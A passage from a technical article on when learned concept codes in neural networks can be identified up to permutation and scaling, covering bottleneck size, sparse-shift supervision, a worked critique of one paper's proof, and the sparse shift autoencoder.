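where A is a matrix whose rank equals the effective dimension, and ν(z) is a remainder with no influence on the predicted probabilities. The remainder can be any function of the concepts, including a nonlinear one. It disappears if the code has exactly as many coordinates as the effective dimension, but spare coordinates give it room. A also stops being invertible when the effective dimension is lower than the number of concepts, in which case "linear recovery" means recovering a few blends and losing the rest.

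With fewer coordinates than the effective dimension, the best code is generically nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt prove this by supposing that a linear code Az is optimal and deriving a contradiction:

1. Because A has too few rows, it maps a whole line of different concept vectors to zero. The predictor then gives all of them equal class probabilities.
2. The true probabilities change along that line. An optimal code has to balance the errors at every point of it, and this is possible only if all classes have the same learned weight vector.
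3. A predictor with identical weights for all classes treats every input alike. Even a slightly informative linear code has a lower loss, so the supposed optimum was not one.

They checked the transition in a simulation with eight effective dimensions and 64 classes. They compared a linear encoder with a network that had three hidden layers, giving each 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 output coordinates. The concepts came from exponential, Gaussian and spherical distributions, and each setting used ten random seeds. With fewer than eight coordinates, the nonlinear encoder always came closer to the true probabilities. With eight or ten, both encoders had a KL divergence near zero.

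Both encoders received the true concepts as input, so this experiment tests which kind of code predicts best, not whether training can undo a distortion. Another of their simulations does test this. It passes five concepts through an invertible nonlinear network and trains an encoder to predict 100 classes. The codes were almost perfectly linear in the concepts. Without constraints on the code or weight decay, which penalises large weights, they remained mixed when Zhou and Klindt scored them coordinate by coordinate, as the theory predicts. (They also prove that requiring non-negative codes can fix the axes under further conditions.)

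A bottleneck with too few coordinates produces a bent code. If a behaviour has three effective dimensions and the bottleneck has only two coordinates, for example, the same change of occupation may move the code in different directions for different people. A bottleneck with too many coordinates, such as three for a behaviour with two effective dimensions, leaves part of the code unconstrained, so that part can record anything.

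### Can one probability supply several directions?

The income example has four classes and the refusal study has three, which is enough for two coordinates. But in both, the classes are ranges of a single output probability, and Goyal and colleagues don't discuss whether such classes can also supply d independent directions. Roeder and colleagues consider their version of this condition mild because weight vectors drawn at random almost never line up. Ranges of one probability are ordered, however, which is a specific reason to expect their weight vectors to line up.

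In the income example, using the same concept values as before, the score gender + 3 × occupation orders the four classes. People in low-income occupations score 0 or 1, women in medium-income occupations 3, men in medium-income occupations 4, and people in high-income occupations 6 or 7. Three thresholds on this score separate the classes, so a log-linear model can approximate the classification as closely as we like using constant terms and weight vectors that are all multiples of (1, 3). Every concept is still the differentiating concept for some pair of classes, so assuming this doesn't guarantee that the weight vectors span a second direction.

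Suppose that two concepts vary continuously and that the class probabilities depend on them only through the probability of "yes", which is a continuous function of both. A continuous function of two variables can't take a different value at every point, so two different combinations of the concepts must give the same probability of "yes". These combinations then have the same log-ratios for all classes, so every difference w_c − w_1 is perpendicular to the line between them. In two dimensions, this means that all the differences lie along one direction. The same reasoning, applied within a plane, rules out a second direction for any number of concepts. Splitting the probability into more ranges therefore adds classes without adding directions.

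Real gender labels and occupation levels are discrete, so this argument doesn't apply to them directly. Discreteness causes another problem when the concepts determine the class with certainty. The true probabilities are then 0 and 1, which a softmax can approach but never reach. L₁ therefore has no minimum, and many codes can push it towards zero, including one that records only the order of the classes. The derivation doesn't apply in this case because it requires the predicted and true probabilities to match exactly.

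The synthetic test by Goyal and colleagues has two Gaussian concepts and the same four groups. If those groups divide the plane as the income groups would, into bands of occupation with the middle band split by gender, no log-linear model can reproduce them. The borders between the high group and each of the two medium groups lie at a constant occupation, so neither w_high − w_men nor w_high − w_women has a gender component. Their difference, w_women − w_men, therefore has none either, so the model could not use gender to separate the medium men from the medium women. Good recovery on such data would be evidence for the training method, but the theorem would not explain it.

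If all the weight vectors lie along one line, the effective dimension is one. By Zhou and Klindt's result, L₁ then makes a two-coordinate code carry a single blend of gender and occupation but does not constrain the rest of the code. The contrastive loss and its span requirement still affect the rest, perhaps usefully, but the proof of axis alignment does not apply because it requires an invertible linear map, which L₁ no longer guarantees.

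Additional outputs would help, although additional ranges can't. Suppose researchers ask the model two yes-or-no questions about each biography, with log-odds γ₁ · z and γ₂ · z. If the answers are independent given the concepts, the four possible pairs of answers form log-linear classes with weight vectors 0, γ₁, γ₂ and γ₁ + γ₂. These vectors span two dimensions whenever the questions weigh gender and occupation in different proportions. Ahuja and colleagues study this setting, with one task per concept. A suitable second question is hard to find. For instance, asking whether the person manages other people would work only if the model's answer depended on gender and occupation alone. If it also depended on age, the behaviour would involve a third concept, and two coordinates might no longer be enough.

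## Why should one-concept shifts select the axes?

If the code is a linear function of the concepts, changing one concept moves the code along one column of the matrix L. If only one coordinate of the code moves, that column has only one non-zero entry. Ahuja and colleagues proved a theorem based on this observation in their work on sparse perturbations, where the learner is given the inputs to compare. Goyal and colleagues use the same argument without this information, so their proof must also account for wrongly matched inputs.

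### When the learner knows the pairs

In the setting of Ahuja and colleagues, the concept vector z comes from an unknown continuous distribution that covers all of d-dimensional space, and an unknown one-to-one function turns it into an observation x. The same m shifts δ₁, …, δ_m then act on every z, and for each x the learner sees the m shifted observations x̃₁, …, x̃_m. It knows which shift produced each one, but not what the shift changed, and it trains an encoder so that

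ẑ(x̃_k) = ẑ(x) + δ̂_k for every x and every k,

where the guesses δ̂_k span all d dimensions. In their experiments, the guesses are random one-sparse vectors. A guess of the wrong size does no harm, because it only changes the unit of that coordinate.

There is no prediction loss here, so we must also use the pairs to show that the code is linear. If we write the code as a function a(z) of the concepts, the equation becomes a(z + δ_k) = a(z) + δ̂_k, so a shift by δ_k changes the code by the same amount from every starting point. The slopes of a must therefore be the same at z and z + δ_k. Under a regularity assumption, this means the slopes never change in the direction δ_k. If the shifts span all d dimensions, the slopes are constant everywhere, and ẑ = Lz plus a constant. This argument doesn't require the shifts to be sparse.

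The regularity assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose the only shifts are by exactly one unit in z₁ and one unit in z₂, and take the code

ẑ₁ = z₁ + 0.1 sin(2πz₂), ẑ₂ = z₂.

Each shift changes a single code coordinate by exactly one, because the sine repeats after a full unit. This code satisfies the training equation, yet its first coordinate depends on both concepts. Ahuja and colleagues' assumption excludes this code. More varied data would also exclude it, since a shift of half a unit in z₂ would change ẑ₁ by different amounts for different inputs.

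The last step uses sparsity. If the true shift is b in concept r alone, and the guess is c in coordinate s alone, linearity gives

L(b e_r) = c e_s,

where e_r is the vector with a one in position r and zeros elsewhere. Column r of L is therefore (c/b) e_s. If raising occupation by 2 always raises the first code coordinate by 5, for example, the column for occupation is (2.5, 0). Two concepts can't share a coordinate, because L would then not be invertible. With one shift for each concept, L can only reorder and rescale.

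Locatello and co-authors proved an earlier result for pairs of observations in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), but it requires the concepts to be independent. The two observations in a pair share some concepts, and the others are redrawn at random. For every concept, the sets of shared concepts in two random pairs must have some chance of overlapping in that concept alone. Any generative model that reproduces the distribution of pairs must then keep the concepts on separate coordinates, though it may stretch each one. Ahuja and colleagues allow correlated concepts, but they need the same shifts to apply to every input, or at least to every small neighbourhood of inputs.

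### Shifts that move a block of concepts

An action may move a ball both sideways and upwards, changing two concepts at once. Suppose each shift changes a block of p concepts, the blocks don't overlap, and the learner knows which shifts act on the same block. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the code then separates the blocks but may mix the concepts within each one. In the ball example, the code gives each ball its own two coordinates, which need not be horizontal and vertical.

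Overlapping blocks can separate the concepts further. Suppose some shifts move one ball at a time, while others move the horizontal positions of two balls together or their vertical positions together. The first kind of shift implies that one code coordinate depends only on ball 1's horizontal and vertical positions. The second implies that the same coordinate depends only on the two balls' horizontal positions. It must therefore depend on ball 1's horizontal position alone. In general, when two blocks overlap, the code isolates the concepts they share and the concepts unique to each.

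Suppose d concepts are arranged in a circle and every run of p neighbours forms a block. If p is less than d and divides it evenly, and each block has p independent shifts, the code recovers every concept up to order and scale. This takes p × d shifts, compared with d for one-sparse shifts.

If the learner doesn't know which shifts share a block, it can try each possible grouping, train an encoder for each, and check that no more than p code coordinates change on held-out shifts. Ahuja and colleagues prove that this works but describe the search as computationally intractable.

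Their experiments mostly agree with the theorem for one-sparse shifts. On synthetic data with 6, 10 or 20 concepts, the MCC was 0.99 when every example came with all d shifts. With one random shift per example, it fell to 0.88 for 20 normally distributed concepts and 0.82 for 20 uniform ones. On rendered images of two to four balls, the MCC was at least 0.975.

The image results for blocks of two coordinates were weaker. In one condition, the MCC was 0.710 for two balls, 0.817 for three and 0.866 for four. Ahuja and colleagues describe an imperfect encoder that their training produced. When one ball moves by c, its predicted position moves by c/2, and each of the other n − 1 predictions moves by c/(2(n − 1)) in the opposite direction. They show that, under simplifying conditions, the gradient is zero at this point, so training can stop there. If the positions are independent and have equal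 variance, this encoder's MCC is √((n − 1)/n), which rises with the number of balls, from 0.707 for two to 0.816 for three and 0.866 for four. These values nearly match the reported scores, which suggests that training did stop there. The theorem doesn't cover this encoder, which isn't invertible because it loses the average position of the balls.

### The proof without known pairs

Goyal and colleagues get linearity from the prediction loss L₁, so they need the pairs only for the final step. They assume that each concept r has two classes, k and l, containing inputs x_k and x_l with z_l = z_k + b e_r. The learner searches these classes for two inputs whose codes differ in a single coordinate s. The proof then considers two cases.

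If the search finds x_k and x_l, then column r of L has one non-zero entry, in row s, by the same argument as before. The argument applies to every concept, so L is a permutation with scaling.

The search may instead match two inputs that differ in several concepts but whose codes, because of the mixing in L, still differ only in coordinate s. To rule this out, Goyal and colleagues suppose that coordinate s depends both on concept r and on another concept, u:

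1. Start from x_k and raise concept r by b, which leads to x_l in the other class. Coordinate s changes by b L_sr, where L_sr is the entry of L in row s and column r.
2. Now change concept u by −b L_sr/L_su. This cancels the change in coordinate s.
3. If the resulting concept vector is still in class l, an input from class k and an input from class l have the same value on coordinate s.

Goyal and colleagues call this a contradiction. Under the guess, s is the differentiating concept between the two classes, and by the necessary condition, that concept must change for an input to move from one class to the other.

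But the necessary condition is an assumption about the true concepts, and it holds whichever code the learner chooses. A contradiction arises only if the guessed code coordinate must meet the same condition, which L₂ doesn't require. L₂ requires one pair of inputs that matches the guess, which is the counterpart of the sufficient condition.

A smaller problem also arises with three or more concepts. The necessary condition rules out moving an input from class k into class l by swapping any single concept other than r. The proof needs the stronger condition that every input in k differs from every input in l on r. Suppose class k contains only (0, 0, 0), class l contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and every other combination belongs to a third class. The first concept satisfies Goyal and colleagues' definition of a differentiating concept for k and l, yet (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) have the same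 value for it. With two concepts, the two conditions are equivalent.

### Checking the loss with two concepts

This gap matters only if an entangled code can minimise both losses. Goyal and colleagues don't test this, but a small example can settle it. Let z₁ and z₂ be continuous concepts whose signs define four classes. Changing the sign of z₁ moves an input between the left and right classes, and changing that of z₂ moves it between the upper and lower ones. Each concept is therefore the differentiating concept for two pairs of classes, as the theorem requires.

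These four inputs all have positive z₂. The last column gives the code rotated by 45 degrees:

| Input | Concept values | Class | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.2, 0.5) | Upper left | (0.21, 0.49) |
| B | (0.2, 0.9) | Upper right | (0.78, 0.49) |
| C | (−0.2, 0.9) | Upper left | (0.49, 0.78) |
| D | (0.2, 0.5) | Upper right | (0.49, 0.21) |

A and B differ by 0.4 in both concepts, but their rotated codes differ only in the first coordinate. A one-sparse guess matches that difference exactly, so L₂ is zero for these two classes. The other five pairs of classes also contain such matches. For example, (−0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2) lie in opposite classes and differ only in the second rotated coordinate. The guesses can therefore span both dimensions.

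C and D violate the necessary condition. The guess from A and B implies that the first code coordinate separates upper left from upper right, but C and D have the same value on it despite being in different classes. This is the contradiction in the proof. L₂ doesn't detect it because the minimum depends only on the best pair, not on C and D.

L₁ doesn't rule out the rotated code either, because the predictor can undo any invertible linear map. The example also works when the log-linear assumption holds. A softmax with weight vectors (±t, ±t) makes the class with the matching signs the most likely, and its predictions approach certainty as t grows. If t is finite and each label is sampled from the softmax, the assumption holds exactly. Every class then has members in every region, which makes accidental matches even easier to find.

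So the theorem, as stated in the version submitted to NeurIPS, doesn't follow from the two printed losses. The same problem arises at angles other than 45 degrees, because any code axis that isn't parallel to the borders between neighbouring classes crosses them and therefore allows one-coordinate matches.

### Why the income example is easier

In the income example, minimising over pairs forces the correct axes if the code is linear and the loss reaches zero for all six pairs of classes. As before, gender is coded as 0 or 1 and occupation as 0, 1 or 2. Medium men all have the values (1, 1) and medium women (0, 1), so the gender column of L must have a single non-zero entry. If this column is (c, 0) and the occupation column is (p, q), then q can't be zero, because L is invertible.

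Going from medium men to the high class changes the concepts by either (0, 1) or (−1, 1), so the code changes by (p, q) or (p − c, q). For at least one of these code changes to be one-sparse, p must be 0 or c. Going from medium women to the high class changes the concepts by (0, 1) or (1, 1), so p must also be 0 or −c. Only p = 0 satisfies both requirements, so L does not mix the concepts.

Goyal and colleagues' assumption guarantees only one pair of classes per concept, which would not be enough to select the axes. Consider the code (gender + occupation, occupation). Men and women in medium-income occupations differ only in the first coordinate. A man in a medium-income occupation, with code (2, 1), and a woman in a high-income occupation, with code (2, 2), differ only in the second. These two comparisons span both dimensions, even though the first coordinate mixes gender and occupation.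 Comparing women in medium-income and high-income occupations reveals the mixing, because both coordinates change when only occupation does.

The result also depends on treating occupation as three exact levels. If occupation is instead a salary scale on which medium incomes run from 0.5 to 1.5, the code could be (gender, salary + 0.5 × gender), with gender equal to 1 for men and 0 for women. A medium-income man with salary 0.8 and a medium-income woman with salary 1.3 then both have 1.3 as their second coordinate, so their codes differ only in the first. The other five comparisons can each use two people of the same gender, whose codes differ only in the second coordinate. All six losses are therefore zero, although the second coordinate mixes salary with gender.

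The Gaussian concepts in Goyal and colleagues' synthetic tests allow the same kind of compensation, so the minimum over pairs can't explain the good recovery there either.

### What averaging over inputs changes

The implementation averages over inputs, each with five sampled partners, so to succeed, an entangled code now needs good partners for most inputs instead of one lucky pair.

In the four-class example, suppose both concepts are uniform between −1 and 1. With the copied code, the input (−0.9, 0.5) has many partners in the upper-right class, such as (0.3, 0.5). Along the first axis of the rotated code, both concepts rise together, so z₂ would have to reach at least 1.4, which is outside the range. Half of the inputs have no exact partner along this axis. Averaging therefore penalises the rotated code when the loss compares neighbouring classes.

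Opposite classes have the reverse effect. Upper right and lower left differ in the signs of both concepts, so no single concept differentiates them, and even the correct code has no exact one-sparse match. The rotated code has a match for every input. The table gives the average loss when each pair of classes uses its best single coordinate and the guess can have any size:

| Partners per input | Code | Neighbouring classes | Opposite classes | All six pairs of classes |
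|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, chosen at random | Copied | 0.17 | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| One, chosen at random | Rotated | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | Copied | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Unlimited | Rotated | 0.04 | 0 | 0.03 |

The loss favours the correct code if it includes only neighbouring classes. If it includes all six pairs of classes, the correct and rotated codes tie when there is one random partner, and the loss favours the rotated code when partners are unlimited. Averaging favoured the copied code in the income example because every pair of classes there has a differentiating concept.

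Leaving out the opposite classes would solve the problem here, but that requires knowing which classes they are. That information comes from the high-level model, which the method is supposed to do without.

### Closing the gap

The most direct remedy is to train on pairs that differ in only one concept. Once L₁ has made the code linear, one such pair per concept would be enough in principle, without labels for which concept changed. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen et al., 2019) analyses this kind of supervision, including match-pairing, which uses pairs of inputs known to agree on a chosen factor, and rank-pairing, which uses pairs labelled by which input has the higher value of that factor.

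Someone has to produce the pairs, however. Goyal and colleagues want to avoid contrastive prompts and concept labels because these steer researchers towards simple concepts they already know how to annotate, such as tense or pronoun use. Changing only one concept can also be difficult. In Ahuja and colleagues' ball example, a ball moved to the edge of a table will fall a moment later, so they use only the observation at the moment of the shift. Similarly, someone who changes the occupation in a biography may also change the education or workplace to fit.

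Another approach is to compare whole classes, each of which involves its own set of concepts. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that if one class involves a concept that another doesn't, the code coordinate for that concept can't depend on any of the other class's concepts. The theorem doesn't require matched inputs, but the classes must influence their concepts in sufficiently varied ways. The models must also reproduce the full distribution of the observations, which is harder than predicting behaviour classes.

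The remedy closest to Goyal and colleagues' proof is to impose the necessary condition on the code. For each guess that coordinate s differentiates classes k and l, the loss could penalise any overlap between the two classes on that coordinate. This would reject the rotated code in the four-class example because the two upper classes, C and D, touch all along the line z₁ = 0. Any coordinate that depends on z₂ therefore takes some of the same values in both classes, so only a coordinate that depends on z₁ alone can separate them.

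If there is a gap between the two classes, a slightly tilted coordinate could still separate them, so the loss would also need the sparse matches. The condition also can't hold exactly under the log-linear assumption, because a softmax with finite weights gives every class a positive probability at every concept vector, so the classes overlap even for the correct code. A practical version would have to tolerate some overlap, and tolerating more would allow more tilt.

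## What if several unknown concepts change at once?

Two texts from a real collection usually differ in several concepts, and nobody has recorded which ones. Joshi and colleagues designed the *sparse shift autoencoder* (SSAE) for such pairs. It needs no behaviour classes and doesn't search for matching inputs. Every pair counts towards the loss, so an entangled code can't achieve a low loss just because a few matches happen to fit it. But the SSAE requires the activations themselves to be linear in the concepts, which Goyal and colleagues don't assume.

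### Why differences help

Take a pair of inputs x and x̃ with concept vectors z and z̃, and let δ = z̃ − z be the shift between them. The set of concepts that change, S, is unknown and can vary from pair to pair. Let V be the set of all concepts that change in at least some pairs. If the activations are linear in the concepts, g(x) = Az, then

g(x̃) − g(x) = Aδ = A_V δ_V,

where A_V keeps only the columns of A that belong to concepts in V. All other concepts have the same value on both sides of every pair, so they cancel.

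This makes superposition less of a problem. Suppose a network has two activation coordinates and three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation vector (1, 1) could come from the third concept or from the first two together. If the third concept never changes within a pair, a difference of (1, 1) can only mean that the first two concepts both rose by one. Likewise, in a language model only the concepts in V need to fit, and there is room for roughly as many of them as there are activation coordinates.

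How much this helps depends on how the texts are paired. Joshi and colleagues describe suitable pairs as easy to obtain, because researchers can pair sentences from Wikipedia or draw any two prompts from a data set at random. But if any two texts can form a pair, V contains every concept that varies in the data. Only constant concepts drop out, and subtracting the average activation would remove those too. To keep V small, the two texts in a pair must share something, such as a topic or a sentence template.

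### The autoencoder

Write Δ for the activation difference g(x̃) − g(x). The SSAE encodes it as δ̂ and then reconstructs it:

δ̂ = W_e(Δ − b_d) + b_e,

Δ̂ = W_d δ̂ + b_d.

Both maps are affine, which means linear apart from an added constant. In theory, the code has exactly one coordinate for each concept in V. Training solves a constrained problem:

minimise E‖Δ − Δ̂‖² subject to E‖δ̂‖₀ ≤ β,

where ‖δ̂‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in the encoded shift. The bound β applies to the average over pairs, so some pairs can change many concepts if others change few.

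### What reconstruction alone recovers

Joshi and colleagues first show that, without the bound, the code is linearly identifiable. They make three assumptions:

- *Linear encoding*: the activations equal Az.
- *Injectivity*: no two different shifts of the concepts in V produce the same activation difference.
- *Spanning shifts*: the shifts that occur in the data span all |V| dimensions, where |V| is the number of concepts in V.

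Because A_V is injective, some matrix A_V⁺ undoes it. An encoder that applies A_V⁺ and a decoder that applies A_V therefore reconstruct every difference perfectly, so any optimal autoencoder must do the same. Ignoring constants for now, this means W_d W_e A_V δ = A_V δ for every shift δ in the data. Because the shifts span the whole space, W_d W_e A_V = A_V. The square matrix M = W_e A_V must then be invertible, because if it mapped a nonzero shift to zero, A_V would too, which contradicts injectivity. The code is therefore δ̂ = Mδ, and the decoder is W_d = A_V M⁻¹.

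The published proof also leaves out the autoencoder's constants, and spanning shifts are no longer enough once these constants are included. Suppose every pair replaces either a masculine word with its feminine counterpart or an English word with its French one, so the shift is always (1, 0) or (0, 1). These shifts span two dimensions. But if a₁ and a₂ are the directions of gender and language, the decoder can store a₂ in its constant b_d and use one coordinate with direction a₁ − a₂. This coordinate is 1 for gender pairs and 0 for language pairs. Reconstruction is perfect and the second coordinate stays at zero, but the only direction the decoder has learned mixes gender and language.

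Removing the constants would repair the proposition. For their main result, Joshi and colleagues add the assumption that shift sizes are continuous. This also rules out this solution, because no constant can replace a whole range of shifts.

### Why mixing raises the count

The bound on non-zero entries is what selects the axes. Suppose that concept 1 changes alone in 40% of pairs, concept 2 changes alone in another 40%, and both change in the remaining 20%. The sizes of the changes vary continuously. The table gives the number of non-zero entries for three codes that all reconstruct the differences perfectly:

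| Code | Only concept 1 changes | Only concept 2 changes | Both change | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied: (δ₁, δ₂) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Sheared: (δ₁ + δ₂, δ₂) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

The copied code has the lowest count, even though a fifth of the pairs change both concepts and no label identifies those pairs. With β = 1.2, it is the only one of the three that satisfies the bound.

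For the general result, Joshi and colleagues assume that the shifts are diverse in two ways:

- *Sufficient support variability*: for every concept k in V, the pairs in which k stays fixed together involve changes in all the other concepts. Put differently, for any two concepts, some pairs change one without the other, and other pairs do the reverse.
- *Continuous shift sizes*: given which concepts change, the sizes of their changes have a probability density, so no exact combination of sizes has a positive probability.

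They then prove that if β equals the true expected number of changing concepts, every optimal code equals the true shift up to permutation and scaling. A code that copies the true shift δ satisfies the bound and reconstructs perfectly, so every optimal code must also reconstruct perfectly and have the form Mδ. A lemma completes the proof by showing that if M is invertible and Mδ has no more non-zero entries on average than δ, then M can only reorder and rescale the entries of δ.

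1. A code coordinate is a weighted sum of certain concept shifts. If none of those concepts changes, the coordinate is zero. If any of them changes, the coordinate is almost surely non-zero, because continuous changes cancel exactly with probability zero.
2. Since M is invertible, each concept can have its own coordinate that depends on it, possibly along with others. (The determinant of M is a sum over such one-to-one assignments, and it would be zero if none existed.) Whenever a concept changes, its assigned coordinate is therefore non-zero, so the code's count can't be lower than the number of changing concepts.
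3. For the two averages to be equal, the coordinate assigned to concept k must be zero whenever k stays fixed. It therefore can't depend on any concept that sometimes changes while k stays fixed.
4. By support variability, every other concept sometimes does so. The coordinate depends on k alone.

The same steps apply to the constants. Adding a constant to a coordinate makes it non-zero even when its concept doesn't change, which increases the number of non-zero coordinates.

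In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) first developed this argument for a different problem. They train one encoder for many prediction tasks, each depending on only a few concepts. The sparse vector in their setting is a task's weights. If the code mixes the concepts, a task that needs only one concept may need weights on several coordinates. Requiring the learned weights to be as sparse as the true ones therefore aligns each coordinate with one concept. Joshi and colleagues replace the weights with the shift and state the argument as a separate lemma.

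Lachapelle and colleagues tested their method on images of simple 3D shapes, with labels that were sparse weighted sums of the true factors plus noise. With a suitable penalty strength, the method recovered the factors even when they were strongly correlated, while correlation badly hurt a baseline that used independent component analysis. This fits the lemma, which does not assume the factors are independent.

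The lemma also applies to single inputs. In *A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) study unpaired observations that each carry information about only some of the underlying variables. They require the code of each observation to be sparse.

### When one concept changes only with another

According to Joshi and colleagues, support variability prevents two concepts from always changing together. It also rules out one-way dependence. For example, two people who live in different countries also live in different cities, but people in different cities may live in the same country.

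Suppose concept 1 changes in every pair, and concept 2 also changes in 40% of them. The copied code has an expected count of 1.4. In the sheared code (δ₁ + cδ₂, δ₂), the first coordinate would be non-zero in every pair even without the cδ₂ term, so adding that term leaves the count at 1.4. The bound therefore can't determine c, even with more data.

The second code coordinate still measures concept 2 alone, but the decoder directions are the columns of A_V M⁻¹, which here are a₁ and a₂ − ca₁. Researchers could therefore read concept 2 correctly from its coordinate, but moving activations along its decoder direction would also change concept 1. The decoder direction for concept 1 changes only that concept, although its coordinate measures a mixture of both.

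Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that, without support variability, some groups of concepts would stay entangled while others separate. They compare this with *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022), which proves that, for concepts that change over time, the pattern of dependencies determines which concepts remain mixed. For an SSAE, step 3 of the proof already limits the mixing, because the coordinate for concept k can include only concepts that never change without k.

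Joshi and colleagues point out that support variability can hold even when every pair changes all but one of the concepts. With three concepts, for instance, the pairs might change concepts 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. No pair isolates a concept, but each concept stays fixed in some pairs while the others change.

In such data, however, the codes' counts differ only slightly. Suppose there are ten concepts and every pair changes nine of them, with each concept equally likely to be the one left out. The correct code has a count of 9. A coordinate that mixes two concepts is non-zero in every pair instead of 90% of them, which raises the count to 9.1. The theorem still holds, but β would have to be accurate to about 1%. Sparser shifts allow a wider range of β. In the earlier example, any β from 1.2 up to 1.6 selects the correct axes.

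### When the concepts have only two values

Step 1 of the lemma relies on changes almost never cancelling exactly. But if gender is coded as 0 or 1, any change in it is +1 or −1. If another concept coded the same way changes in the same pair, either the sum or the difference of the two changes is exactly zero.

Suppose both concepts change in 80% of pairs and each changes alone in 10%. Support variability holds. The copied code has two non-zero entries when both concepts change and one otherwise, for an expected count of 1.8. The code rotated by 45 degrees has coordinates proportional to δ₁ + δ₂ and δ₂ − δ₁. It has one non-zero entry when both concepts change and two otherwise, for an expected count of 1.2. The rotated code is therefore sparser than the copied code, even though the rotated code is entangled and the copied code is correct.

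With β = 1.8, both codes satisfy the bound and reconstruct perfectly, so both are equally good under the objective. Lowering β to 1.2 to get a sparser explanation would rule out the correct code and keep the rotated one. In general, the rotated code has the lower count whenever both concepts change together more often than exactly one does.

Pairing inputs at random can also produce this failure if the concepts are correlated. Suppose two concepts each take two values equally often, such as gender and whether a person works in a high-income occupation, and let ρ be their correlation. Each concept differs in half of all random pairs, so the copied code has an expected count of 1 for any ρ. The first coordinate of the sheared code (δ₁ − δ₂, δ₂) is zero when neither concept changes or both change in the same direction, which becomes more common as ρ rises. Once ρ exceeds 1/3, the sheared code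 has the lower expected count, and at ρ = 0.6 its expected count is 0.84. As Joshi and colleagues say, their theorem allows correlated concepts, but only if the shift sizes are continuous.

One of the paper's data sets comes close to this case. It consists of word pairs that change gender, language or both, in equal numbers. In the printed examples, every pair that changes both goes between a masculine French word and a feminine English one, such as "Taureau" and "Cow". If all such pairs follow this pattern and the changes are exactly ±1, a code with the coordinates δ₁ + δ₂ and δ₂ has the same expected count as the correct code, 4/3, so the bound would not distinguish them. Real activation differences vary somewhat from word to word, so training may still favor one of the two codes.

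Slight variation doesn't fully solve the problem, though. If the changes are spread narrowly around +1 and −1, the sums and differences that used to be zero become very small. An exact count includes them as non-zero, but they are hard to distinguish from zero with any practical measure of sparsity.

Two-valued concepts cause no cancellation if each pair changes only one of them. Lachapelle and colleagues accordingly use a weaker condition than a density: for each set of changing entries, no fixed weighted sum of them may be zero with positive probability. A single entry that is always +1 or −1 meets this condition, as does a set of entries spread evenly over a sphere around the origin. (The constants must still be left out, or the gender and language example above returns.)

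### Replacing the count with absolute values

Gradient descent can't reduce the number of non-zero entries, because that number jumps when an entry leaves zero and is flat everywhere else. In practice, Joshi and colleagues bound the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values that a standard SAE also penalises. The L1 norm depends on the sizes of the changes, which play no role in the lemma.

The most immediate problem is scale. As with L₂, shrinking the code lowers the L1 norm, and enlarging the decoder compensates to preserve the reconstruction. Lachapelle and colleagues face the same problem with their task weights and suggest normalising the code. Joshi and colleagues rescale each decoder column to length one after every training step and apply layer normalisation after the encoder, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Layer normalisation isn't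 affine, so the proofs don't cover an encoder that includes it.

Even with the scale fixed, the L1 norm can be lower for the wrong axes. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length one, and the size of each change is uniform between 0 and 1. If both concepts change in 90% of pairs and each changes alone in 5%, the correct code averages 1.9 nonzero entries, compared with 2.0 for a code rotated by 45 degrees. But the correct code's average L1 norm is 0.95, while the rotated code's is 0.92. Rotation raises the norm when only one concept changes, as in the earlier SAE example, but lowers it when both change by similar amounts, which happens often enough here to lower the average. All the assumptions about the shifts hold in this example, so the failure comes entirely from replacing the count of nonzero entries with the L1 norm.

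The L1 norm is also less tolerant of an inaccurate bound than the exact count. Suppose each pair changes exactly one of the two concepts, with each changing half the time. If β is 20% too high, the exact count still excludes every mixed code, because even the mildest mixing raises the count by 50%. With the L1 norm, the same error allows the axes to rotate by up to 13 degrees, because a small rotation increases the norm only slightly.

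Joshi and colleagues use a constraint instead of a standard SAE's penalty, partly to avoid *feature suppression*, in which the penalty shrinks the code below its correct size. A constraint has no effect once the code satisfies it, so a large enough β causes no shrinkage. To enforce the constraint, they give it an adjustable weight in the loss. Training changes the autoencoder to lower the combined loss and raises the weight whenever the code exceeds the bound.

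### Choosing the bound and the size of the code

The theorem requires β to equal the average number of concepts that change, which a researcher with unlabelled pairs doesn't know. If β is too low, no code can both satisfy the constraint and reconstruct perfectly, so neither proposition applies. If β is high enough, the constraint has no effect, and the code is again determined only up to a linear map.

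Among settings with reasonably low reconstruction error, Joshi and colleagues choose the one at which separate training runs agree most. Reconstruction error alone isn't enough to choose a setting, since every sufficiently high bound allows perfect reconstruction. To measure agreement, they train the autoencoder from five random seeds, compute the MCC between the codes of each pair of runs, and take the median of the ten results. This procedure, called *unsupervised disentanglement ranking*, uses no concept labels, whereas Goyal and colleagues used them to choose settings for their biographies.

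Agreement between runs is a sensible criterion because runs that are free to mix the concepts will usually mix them differently. But in the example where both two-valued concepts change in 80% of pairs, a tight bound could lead every run to the same rotated code. The runs would then agree perfectly even though they all mix the concepts.

The number of concepts in V is also unknown. With too few coordinates, perfect reconstruction is impossible. Joshi and colleagues therefore use many more coordinates than they expect to need. In their main language-model experiments, the code has as many coordinates as the activations.

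Spare coordinates would be harmless if the bound used the exact count of nonzero entries and β were correct. Perfect reconstruction requires |V| of the code's coordinates to form an invertible map of the shifts. By the lemma, the expected count for these coordinates alone is at least the true one, with equality only if they are axis-aligned. Since the bound allows no more than the true count, these coordinates must be axis-aligned and the rest must always be zero.

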